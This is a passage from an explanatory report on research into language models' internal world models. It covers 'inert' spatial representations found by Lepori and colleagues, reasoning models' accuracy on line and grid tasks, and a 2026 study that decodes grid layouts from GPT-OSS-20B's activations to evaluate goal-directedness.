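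The models could learn the rule itself. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75 per cent right on the small grid. In the original version, the activations for the words in the examples matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* when a model contains it but doesn't use it for the task.

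Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which can write out their reasoning first, did much better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they had the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues couldn't examine these models' activations, so the results don't show whether the models had an inert representation or none at all. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer systems are much better at learning an unfamiliar environment and using what they learn.

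A limited search found no experiment that changes a large language model's internal world model while keeping its goal, and also changes its goal while keeping its world model. The closest work it found is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which examines GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, as it moves around a grid. The researchers decode the layout of the grid from the model's activations, then check whether its moves make sense given that layout. An agent that walks into a dead end may be steering well with a wrong world model, and this method can distinguish that case from poor steering. But the method changes neither the model's representation of the grid nor its goal, so it can't show whether the model could keep one if the other changed.
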